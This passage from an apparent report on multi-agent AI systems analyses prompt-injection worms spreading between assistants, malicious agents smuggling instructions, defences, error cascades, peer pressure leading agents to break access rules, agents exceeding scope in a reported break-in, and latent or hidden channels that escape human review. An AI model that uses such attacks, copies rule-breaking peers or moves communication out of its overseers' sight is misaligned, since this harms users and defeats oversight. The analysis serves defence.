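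Morris II could not control who received an email, so the private information went to the user's correspondents and not to the attacker. The leaked information was also visible in the draft, and so was the attack text unless the attacker found a way to hide it. Anyone who read the draft before sending it would have had a good chance of noticing. The experiment took place in a laboratory, so it shows that such a worm is feasible but not that one has spread through real email systems.

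### When an attack spreads

Whether a self-copying attack grows or dies out depends on how many other agents each affected agent affects on average:

new agents affected = agents contacted × chance that each contact succeeds

If the result is above 1, the attack tends to grow. If it is below 1, the attack eventually dies out.

Suppose each email from an infected assistant has a 20% chance of infecting the recipient's assistant, in line with the Morris II result. If the assistant emails ten different people before someone cleans it, it infects two others on average. The number of new infections then doubles each round, and after five rounds the total is 63 assistants, counting the first. If someone cleans each assistant after only three emails, the average falls to 0.6 and the whole outbreak infects about 2.5 assistants. A filter that blocks 60% of copies would also contain the outbreak, since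 it would reduce the average for ten emails from 2 to 0.8. A filter can therefore stop an attack from spreading widely even if it misses many messages, though each infected assistant could still leak data.

These figures are averages. Even when each assistant affects two others on average, there is an 11% chance that none of the first assistant's ten emails succeeds. Growth also slows as more emails reach assistants that are already affected, and some recipients do not use an AI assistant.

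Lee and Tiwari observed this slowdown in a simulated town where agents powered by GPT-4o talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the attack reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in an average of 4.7 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11. The spread depended on the agents' memories, because each agent recalled only a few past conversations at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The attack text included instructions that made the scoring model raise the text's score from about 2 to 10 out of 10. Without this manipulation, agents stopped recalling the text and the infection died out after three turns.

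### Tests from 2026

The newest models in these four studies date from July 2025, so their success rates are out of date. Studies from 2026 show that the same kinds of attack work in more realistic systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack on a widely used agent framework. A single message could infect an agent, and one of the three routes tested succeeded 82% of the time across models. The attack spread for up to five steps, weakening mainly because models degraded the text as they passed it on.

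Two other demonstrated attacks spread through files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents a worm that moves between different agent frameworks through files that agents save and later reread. Clearing an agent's context window would not remove the worm, because the agent could reload the instruction from the file. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. This makes it particularly relevant to software development, where agents already work together most often.

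In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a wider range of attacks on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, trying 50 attack texts on each of 14 routes. Attacks through tool outputs, such as retrieved documents, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for messages between agents and 19% for text that a user entered directly. The study used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and reports only the highest rate among the three for each route. None of these 2026 studies repeats the four earlier experiments on the newest models, so they don't show how much safer those models are.

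### When the other agent is malicious

An attacker can also run one of the agents, instead of planting hostile text for agents the attacker doesn't control to pass on. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one version of this "agent session smuggling". A user's agent asks the attacker's remote agent for help, and the remote agent sends extra instructions in the same conversation before returning the answer.

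Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one, the research assistant asked harmless-looking clarification questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. The developer's screen showed these exchanges, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary.

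Unlike a doctored invoice, a malicious agent can adapt each message to the previous reply. According to Unit 42, the technique doesn't rely on a flaw in A2A and could work wherever agents remember a conversation and trust each other. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. Unit 42 had not observed the technique in real attacks, and two demonstrations are too few to show how often it would succeed. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect against such threats.

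Unit 42 recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. In the second demonstration, this would have given the user a chance to reject the share purchase. Unit 42 also suggests comparing the conversation with the original request and ending it if the subject changes. That check might catch a share purchase in the middle of a request for news, but it might miss a clarifying question about the user's portfolio, which could seem relevant.

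### Filters

A filter examines text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Many companies would naturally put one where outside material enters the system, but a filter there does not check messages between agents. Paul and Nandy placed filters at every agent's boundary. Each filter checked the message's format and length and used a small AI model to detect instructions inside data. With these filters as the only added defence, the success rate fell from 43% to 9.5% for attacks through tool outputs but remained at 31% for attacks through messages between agents. One plausible reason is that legitimate messages between agents also contain instructions, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from them.

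The filters also had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that is the rate per message and the errors are independent, a job with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

Cohen and colleagues designed a filter specifically for worms. It checks each draft for long passages copied from the emails that the assistant used to write it. In the main test, it detected every copy of the worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who try to evade it. It would also miss the invoice fraud, because the claims agent's payment request contains little copied text apart from an account number.

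Labelling messages is a simpler approach. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, which on its own reduced the attack's success by only 5%. A special symbol distinguishing agents' text from the user's stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after they adapted the attack to the symbol. The name and symbol together stopped all the attacks they tried, though they warn that automatically generated attacks might still get through. Han found that labelling untrusted content markedly improved models' recognition of attacks. These labels described how trustworthy the content was as well as where it came from, which may be why they helped more than a name.

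### Training models to resist

Developers can also train models to resist injection. Han describes two approaches. One trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above outside data. The other puts instructions and data in separate marked sections and trains the model to follow only what is in the instruction section.

Both approaches need someone to decide whether another agent's message is data or an instruction. If the payment agent's developer treats the claims agent's request as data, the payment agent will never pay anyone. If the developer treats it as an instruction, the payment agent will act on the attacker's account number just as it would a genuine one. Training can make the claims agent less likely to accept the small print, but it can't show the payment agent which account belongs to the hospital.

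### Why a low average failure rate is not enough

Paul and Nandy report that four combined defences, including filters and restricted permissions, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, though the rates they list by category imply a figure closer to 3%. Either would be a large improvement, but an attacker could concentrate on the route most likely to succeed. Before the defences, success rates ranged from 16% to 48% depending on the route. Even at 4.2% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

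Attackers can also adapt to defences. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attack texts, but cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. However, published research may overstate the overall risk. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and found that work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1.

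A self-copying attack can spread even at a low infection rate if agents have many contacts. If each message had a 4.2% chance of infecting its recipient, an agent that contacted 10 others would infect 0.42 on average, and the attack would die out. An agent that contacted 100 would infect about four, and the attack would spread. The same model could therefore be safe in a small group and dangerous in a large network.

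An average attack success rate also counts every successful injection equally, although a misfiled claim does far less harm than a stolen payment. For this reason, some designs, such as CaMeL, limit what an agent can do even after an injection succeeds.

Finally, a success rate doesn't show which defence worked. Han separates attacks the model refused from those it tried to carry out but other software blocked. Suppose two insurers each test 1,000 doctored invoices and make no fraudulent payments. At the first, the claims agent ignored the small print every time. At the second, it requested the payment every time, but the bank's software rejected the unknown account. The first insurer is vulnerable to a more persuasive invoice, and the second to anyone who can add an account to the approved list, including an agent with permission to update supplier details.

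## Errors and peer influence that spread between agents

The insurer's agents can also reject a valid claim with no attacker involved. If the claims agent misreads the ambiguous date on the wrist claim as 4 March, before the man's cover began, it passes that date to the agent that writes to customers. The second agent does its job correctly but drafts a wrongful refusal because the date it received is wrong.

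### How a guess becomes a fact

Like the payment agent in the invoice fraud, the second agent sees only the claims agent's message, which gives the date without any sign that it was a guess. Even if the claims agent had written "probably 4 March, but the format is ambiguous", an orchestrator could drop the warning at the next step, because summarising twenty messages means leaving something out and "probably" looks less important than the date.

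*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, but the sequence still ended in a confident estimate.

Restrictions can disappear in the same way. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different principals had to cooperate or negotiate. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had its own documents and permissions. When they delegated work, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened their principals' conditions, such as a maximum price or a requirement for approval.

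Two agents can use the same word for different things. An insurer's claims agent might report that a claim is "settled", meaning the insurer has agreed to pay it. If the payment agent uses "settled" for claims the insurer has already paid, it won't send the money. Both records contain the same word, so software that compares them finds no conflict. A shared schema could define the term in advance. In the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents that filed matching records had compared their wording beforehand.

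A receiving agent could avoid many of these errors by checking the original source. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent did so to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated a calculation. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on text that a peer had quoted, without opening any of the sites. The study's design partly explains this finding, because in some scenarios only one agent could browse the web or had a given document. The researchers also relied on automated labelling, which may have missed some checks.

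Noticing a contradiction did not always help either. In one run, a merchant's agent told a shopper's agent that new stock would arrive in 18 days, while a warehouse record listed units as available. The shopper's agent noted the conflict but gave up on the purchase.

### The reliability of a chain

If each step in a chain succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all n steps succeed is

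pⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of steps right has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of an error-free result rises to 82% (0.996⁵⁰), about the same as for an unchecked chain of ten steps.

If the check can only stop the chain, not correct the error, the share of correct results stays at 36%. About 55% of runs stop, and about 8% finish with an error that the check missed. Without the check, 64% would finish with an error, so stopping is still a large improvement if somebody can deal with the stopped runs.

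A check can also introduce errors. Suppose a chain has 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and a check corrects 80% of errors but turns 1% of correct steps into wrong ones. The chain then succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 82% if the check left every correct step alone. Because most steps are correct to begin with, the check introduces about one error per hundred steps and misses only 0.4.

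Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the formula pessimistic. If 2% of files cause errors at every step and the rest cause none, the 50-step chain succeeds 98% of the time, although the error rate per step is unchanged. But clustering also makes the check less dependable, because a checker that has trouble with the same files as the agent it checks will catch far fewer than 80% of the errors.

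### Why agreement between agents proves little

Suppose the insurer asks a second agent to read the date, which has only two possible readings, and each agent misreads one such date in ten. If the errors are independent, both agents are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in about 1.2% of cases. If both run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are wrong in 10% of cases, the same error rate as a single agent.

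Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because the developer had built one on the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them. These pairs are extreme, but the study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so agreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

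Voting can also fail when models share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires a test with known answers.

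Complete agreement on a wrong answer is rarer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed on 160 of them, but they all chose the same wrong answer on just one, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. A large and varied group of models will therefore often show some disagreement when it is wrong, while two agents running on the same model are much less likely to disagree.

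### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of complete runs (traces) from seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces. Annotators using the list agreed closely, scoring 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the larger dataset, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces.

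The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories, and the wrist claim could fail in any of them. A claims agent with no instructions for ambiguous dates would be a system design issue. A message that omits the doubt about the date would be inter-agent misalignment. A final check that confirms the refusal letter is complete, but not that its reason is true, would be a task verification failure.

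Cemri and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the frequencies they found are out of date. Their failure categories have lasted better, since Shekkizhar and colleagues found distorted handoffs and unchecked claims in systems built on much newer models, though they make no claim about how common each failure is.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, examined how the arrangement of agents affects errors. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. The most capable models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of tokens, so every message between agents left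 fewer tokens for the task itself.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification in traces | Tasks completed | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | None possible |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 3.2% |
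| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work and checks results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator checks results, and agents also message each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 12.4% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work errors caused, not of how much more often independent agents failed. Single agents already failed on 53% of tasks, so the failure rate could not even double. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate. The average completion rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.2 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams.

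Kim and colleagues also found that amplification in the traces did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other factors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 figure without this qualification, directly after a theorem about failure probabilities, which are a different quantity.

Kim and colleagues sorted errors into four types: contradictions, numerical drift (such as accumulated rounding mistakes), omitted context and coordination failures. Omitted context, the type closest to the insurer's missing "probably", had a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. But more communication did not always help. Numerical drift was worse in hybrid teams, at 26.4%, than in centralised or decentralised ones, at 18.3%.

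### Copying what other agents do

Agents can also influence each other's conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the break-in, one agent wrote that the exploit it was considering was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That message suggests peer influence but cannot prove it, since the agent might have continued anyway. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that tested the effect directly. An agent in a fictional finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted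 these updates, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times while changing one thing.

The agent opened the restricted folder less often when its teammates pressured it to do so. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without pressure, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour.

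Teammates who changed sides had the opposite effect. In these runs, teammates first promised to respect the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They did not ask the agent to do the same. The violation rate was 44% when no teammate reversed, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did. The two sets of runs had different baselines, so the results for arguments should be compared with 33% and those for reversals with 44%.

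In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never cited its teammates as a reason. In about 90% of them it gave no explanation, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction was no longer in force. An investigator who read only that agent's log would miss its teammates' influence.

The result has several limits. Check Point tested one model, which Laurmaa does not name, and adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An agent that almost never breaks a rule might be much harder to sway. The scripted teammates were also unusually well coordinated, although in a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential. Check Point sells software to control AI agents, and Laurmaa ends the article by recommending it.

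The reversals may have given the agent evidence as well as putting pressure on it. If eight colleagues accept a rule and then all ignore it, one reasonable explanation is that the rule has changed. Laurmaa suggests something similar. The agent should still have asked, but its behaviour looks less like blind imitation on this reading.

Other research supports the general effect, though not Check Point's exact numbers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models answered a question alone and then again after learning that several peers all preferred another answer. When they abandoned a correct answer, they mostly switched to the group's answer. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that agents assigned a lower status were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful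 requests, although some differences linked to status were subtle.

Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the company Emergence AI, Claude agents stayed peaceful when they lived only with each other but took up intimidation and theft among agents running on other models. The simulation had just five worlds of ten agents each, so chance could explain some of the difference.

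Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal why it went wrong. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on software problems alongside five simulated peers. The model's reasoning scored about 0.71 out of 1 for use of evidence, but only 37% of its final answers were correct. The study attributes this gap to conformity. On a different set of tasks, the reasoning scored only 0.21 while 53% of the answers were correct, so the score does not reliably measure what the model had worked out.

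People also conform to their peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants gave a clearly wrong answer in about 32% of the critical trials after everyone else in the group had given it. A clerk who saw eight colleagues ignore a rule might well ignore it too.

### When cross-checking helps

Peer influence can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer or to fix a wrong one. *Conformity Mitigations* therefore measured both how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong and how often it accepted a correction when they were right. The fixes it examined improved one measure but worsened the other, so training agents to ignore their peers will probably also make them reject some valid corrections.

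Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for checking. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in teams where an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where structured figures made answers easier to verify. Centralised teams also completed 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, partly because agents could research news, regulatory filings and operations in parallel.

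In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, completion fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% for a centralised team. Teams generally stopped improving results once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Part of the loss in performance came from the fixed token budget, so a company willing to pay for more computation might get better results from the same checks.

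Debate works badly when the participants are too similar and too ready to agree. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, debated difficult mathematics problems. At least one copy found the correct answer independently in 53.0% of cases, but the group's final answer was correct in only 20.7%. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gap on the same problems was 5.7 percentage points. The study concludes that copies did better when they reviewed their own work in isolation than when they debated without guidance. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) point out in *When collaboration fails* that debate also depends on honest participants. A malicious agent could therefore use it to spread an error.

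Using an orchestrator can also help errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread through groups of agents. In the model, errors, like self-copying instructions, multiply at first if they spread through the group's connections faster than agents correct them. In the study's experiments, errors quickly reached most of the group when agents communicated through a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised groups. This can be consistent with the low amplification that Kim and colleagues found for centralised teams, because an orchestrator that checks its workers can stop their mistakes, but a mistake that it makes or accepts reaches all of them.

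These results suggest that checkers work better when they answer before seeing other agents' answers and work from the original material. Ordinary software is better still where it can do the job, because another agent's confidence does not affect its output. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only when the system enforced it. In one run, an automatic comparison failed the round after finding that two results differed by up to 13.76.

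None of this would resolve the date on the wrist claim if the checker saw only the date. Even a second agent reading it independently, on a different model, would have to guess what 03/04 means. The insurer needs another source, such as an admission date in the discharge letter or a call to the claimant.

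## Messages that people cannot read

The insurer could settle the date on the wrist claim by phoning the claimant, but someone there first has to notice that the date is ambiguous. So far, noticing this has only required reading the claims agent's message. Agents can also communicate in ways that are harder or impossible for people to read, from abbreviations to a model's internal numbers, which contain no text.

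### Shorthand and invented codes

Dense shorthand is the easiest kind of hard-to-read message to work out. A claims agent might write "CLM 4471 wrist 03/04 inv EUR 612 OK pay" instead of full sentences, and a person with a glossary could still follow it. Missing context is often the bigger obstacle, as it was for the investigators of the OpenAI agents' message board.

When agents invent a code, people have no glossary for reading it. *Deal or No Deal?*, by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, describes agents that researchers at Facebook trained in 2017 to divide books, hats and balls between them. Each agent had private values for the items and scored points for what it obtained. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised against each other. When both agents kept learning, their wording drifted away from English into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".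 Some news reports described a secret language and a company that had shut the agents down in alarm.

The agents drifted from proper English because they scored points for the deal, and nothing in the score rewarded proper English. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they let only one agent learn and kept the other fixed after it had learned to imitate humans. The experiment is evidence that training for results alone can make messages less readable, but not that the agents meant to hide anything. The same drift could happen wherever developers train agents together and reward only the final result.

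### Sound and binary formats

GibberLink, which Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a hackathon in February 2025, caused a similar misunderstanding. In their demonstration, one voice agent phones another at a hotel to ask about a wedding. Once both have established that they are AI agents, they switch from speech to rapid chirps, as the developers had told them to do. The chirps come from ggwave, a public software library that encodes text as tones. Many viewers took them for a private machine language, but anyone with the library can decode a recording, and the demonstration displays the text on screen.

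The chirps were not much faster than speech. The library transmits roughly 8 to 16 bytes a second, and a person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second. The main advantage is that neither agent has to generate or recognise a voice.

Nobody can read the raw bytes of compressed files and other binary formats, but a decoder restores the exact message. Encrypted messages also require a key. A company can keep this traffic reviewable by storing the decoder and any keys with its records. Agents can deliberately hide messages from monitors, but they can do that in fluent English too, so unfamiliar output is weak evidence of an intent to hide something.

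### How agents exchange internal states

Latent communication leaves nothing to decode. One agent passes on numbers from inside its model, and the next agent's model uses them directly.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer of the model revises this list using information from earlier tokens, producing a hidden state. To write text, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token, leaving the rest of the information in the hidden state out of the text.

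The model also keeps a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For every token, each layer stores a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. According to *Agent Primitives* (2026), sharing caches relies on the assumption that the model's next token depends only on the cache, not on the text that produced it. A model that receives another agent's cache can therefore continue as if it had read the text.

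LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, builds on this idea. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model, and only the solver writes text. The planner reads the question, then feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token, after a fixed matrix adjusts the state to resemble the model's normal inputs. The planner repeats this step, and accuracy peaks at around 40 to 80 repetitions. The system then places the planner's cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer, and the critic continues from there.

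The cache covers everything the sender has read and worked out. In the wrist claim, a payment agent that received the claims agent's full cache would also receive the invoice's small print and the discharge letter.

One model cannot directly use a different model's cache, because the two represent the same content with different numbers. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) train a small network to translate between them. Both models read the same question. The network combines their caches and adds the result to the receiving model's cache, and a trained switch at each layer turns the addition on or off. Neither model changes during training. The receiving model still needs its own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with the translated one, average accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.0% for the full design.

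*Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes RecursiveMAS, which passes hidden states between different models through small trained links. It also connects the last agent back to the first, so the group can work through a problem several times before the last agent writes the answer. These are three of many designs, and the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 main methods.

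### Raw size and usable information

Internal states are much larger than text. Qwen3-8B, an open model that several of these studies use, has vectors of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, one vector holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most

log₂(150,000) ≈ 17 bits

In theory, one vector could therefore hold up to about 3,800 tokens. This is an upper limit, because tiny differences between numbers may not affect the receiver and most combinations of numbers never occur. Zou, Qiu and colleagues make an assumption about how models represent concepts and get a much lower estimate, that latent reasoning in Qwen3-8B can be 377 times as efficient as text. Their figure matches a vector in which each number has three distinguishable values instead of 65,536.

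A more basic limit is that the sender's cache in LatentMAS is the result of a fixed calculation on what the sender has read. However large the cache is, it cannot contain facts that were in neither that text nor the model. If the receiver runs on the same model and has read the same material, the cache can save it work but cannot give it new facts.

In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) tested whether the information that text leaves out is useful. Converting internal states to text and back destroyed 88% of the measured features, but the latent channel only matched text on tasks involving concepts in different languages. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encoded surface form rather than the meaning the tasks required.

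Large messages also take a lot of bandwidth and storage. At 16 bits per number, Qwen3-8B's cache is about 147 megabytes for every thousand tokens, while the text itself is only a few kilobytes. *KVMARK* (2026) cites a compression method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions in the cache, which still leaves about 15 megabytes or more per thousand tokens.

### Reported gains

All three systems are faster than agents that exchange text, and their developers report higher accuracy.

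| System | Models tested | Accuracy | Speed compared with text | Tokens compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly at the small end | 3.1 to 5.4 points above text | 2.5 times as fast on average | The sender writes none |
| LatentMAS | 3 to 14 billion | 2.8% or 4.6% above text, depending on the arrangement | 4 to 4.3 times as fast | 70.8% to 83.7% fewer |
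| RecursiveMAS | 1 to 9 billion | 8.3% above the best alternative on each benchmark | 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast | 34.6% to 75.6% fewer |

The speed gains come from not having to write a message. In one Cache-to-Cache test, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, while merging the caches took 90 milliseconds.

LatentMAS's headline accuracy improvement of up to 14.6% is over a single agent, so much of it may come simply from using several agents. Compared with text-based teams in the sequential arrangement, LatentMAS was more accurate by an average of about 1.5 percentage points across the 24 results listed for Qwen3 models, though the text-based teams did better in four of them. The 8.3% accuracy improvement for RecursiveMAS is relative, and equals about 5.7 percentage points.

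Most of Cache-to-Cache's accuracy gain did not depend on a second model. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the receiver's average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.0%. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, accuracy reached 46.4%, about 86% of the improvement. Exchanging text instead gave 42.6% with no extra training, whereas the Cache-to-Cache network had trained on 500,000 examples.

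None of these experiments used a model near the current frontier. Fu and colleagues found smaller relative gains for larger receiving models, which already contained more of the information the sender could provide, so the benefit may shrink further in the most capable models.

### What the receiver uses

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of a latent message, because the extra input might help regardless of what it contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) by giving the receiver a cache from a different problem.

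On standard benchmarks in mathematics, science and medicine, swapping in another question's cache made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B solved 93.68% of the mathematics problems with either the right or the wrong LatentMAS cache. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver therefore benefited from having a normal cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

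The result reversed when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list matching four made-up names to four made-up words, then asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it scored 23% to 25%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a cache from another question's list, about 64% of its answers matched that list instead.

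The same test detected no transfer of specific facts through the released version of Cache-to-Cache, and a little through KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some layers. Cheng and colleagues tested one released configuration of each, so other versions might transfer more.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar audit of LatentMAS on harder mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, latent messages raised accuracy by 15 points. Messages from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, and the content specific to the problem added the other 6.7. With Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 8.1 and 1.9. The two tests covered only 60 and 40 problems, and the 1.9-point effect could be zero. Together, the audits suggest that a cache can transmit private facts very well, but that reported benchmark gains often depend little on what the sender worked out about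 the problem.

### Whether any product uses latent communication

None of the three systems is a commercial product, and no company appears to have announced agents that exchange internal states instead of messages. Many customers could not build such a system on a commercial model, because they reach the model through an interface that returns text but not caches. Cheng and colleagues also point out that sharing caches directly requires the sender and receiver to use compatible versions of a model. An insurer and a hospital, for example, would have to agree on a model or train a translator between their two models.

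In the closest established practice, a provider stores the cache of a long text so that the model doesn't have to process the text again. DroidSpeak, a research system that Zhang and Emu describe, lets different models with the same architecture reuse such a cache. In both cases, a person can still read the text. The lack of announcements is weaker evidence about AI developers' internal systems, where one company controls every model and can access every cache.

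### Traits carried by ordinary-looking data

Readable text can also carry information that no reader can see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a model without the preference had no such effect.

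The method also transmitted harmful behaviour. Cloud and colleagues used numbers from a model that had learned to give harmful answers, and filtered out numbers with bad associations. Although a person checking the remaining data would have found only numbers, a model trained on it still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The trait generally did not transfer between models built on different base models, which suggests that the signal depends on details that models with the same base share, rather than on a meaning that any model could pick up. Transfer also required training. When Cloud and colleagues instead placed the numbers in the second model's context window, the trait did not transfer, so a payment agent would not absorb a claims agent's preferences just by reading its messages.

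A company that trains new agents on the output of old ones risks passing on their faults. If the insurer trained its next claims agent on a year of messages from the current one, and both came from the same base model, people might read every message and still miss a fault that the new agent would inherit. The insurer would also need to record which model produced the data and test the new agent's behaviour.

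### Whether a text copy is faithful

A company that uses latent communication could require a text copy of each message. For example, LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes text from the same context as its latent message, but only the latent message goes to the next agent.

These copies can help locate a mistake. In one problem, a doll cost as much as three action figures, and a red car cost $4. The refiner's text copy wrongly added the car's price to the doll's price, and the solver's final answer repeated the error.

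Zou, Qiu and colleagues checked 100 text copies by hand on school-level mathematics problems. The copy was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. This test is too weak to support their conclusion that the copies are a reliable probe of the latent messages. A model that works through the same problem twice will often get it right both times or wrong both times, even if the text doesn't describe the latent message at all.

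A faithful copy would have to include everything in the message that affects the receiver. A stronger test would plant a fact in the sender's cache, such as a different account number, and check whether the copy mentioned it. Researchers could also give the receiver only the copy and see whether it acted the same way. Ordinary text messages don't need these tests because the reviewer and the receiving agent see the same words, although those words may not reveal why the sender wrote them.

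Systems that mix text with latent tokens, which people cannot read, can mislead because the text looks like the whole message. In *HyLaT* (2026), agents exchange both. In the second round of an exchange, one agent's latent output drew mainly on the other's latent tokens, and its text drew partly on its own latent tokens. These patterns suggest that a person reading only the text would miss part of the exchange, though they don't prove what caused the final answer.

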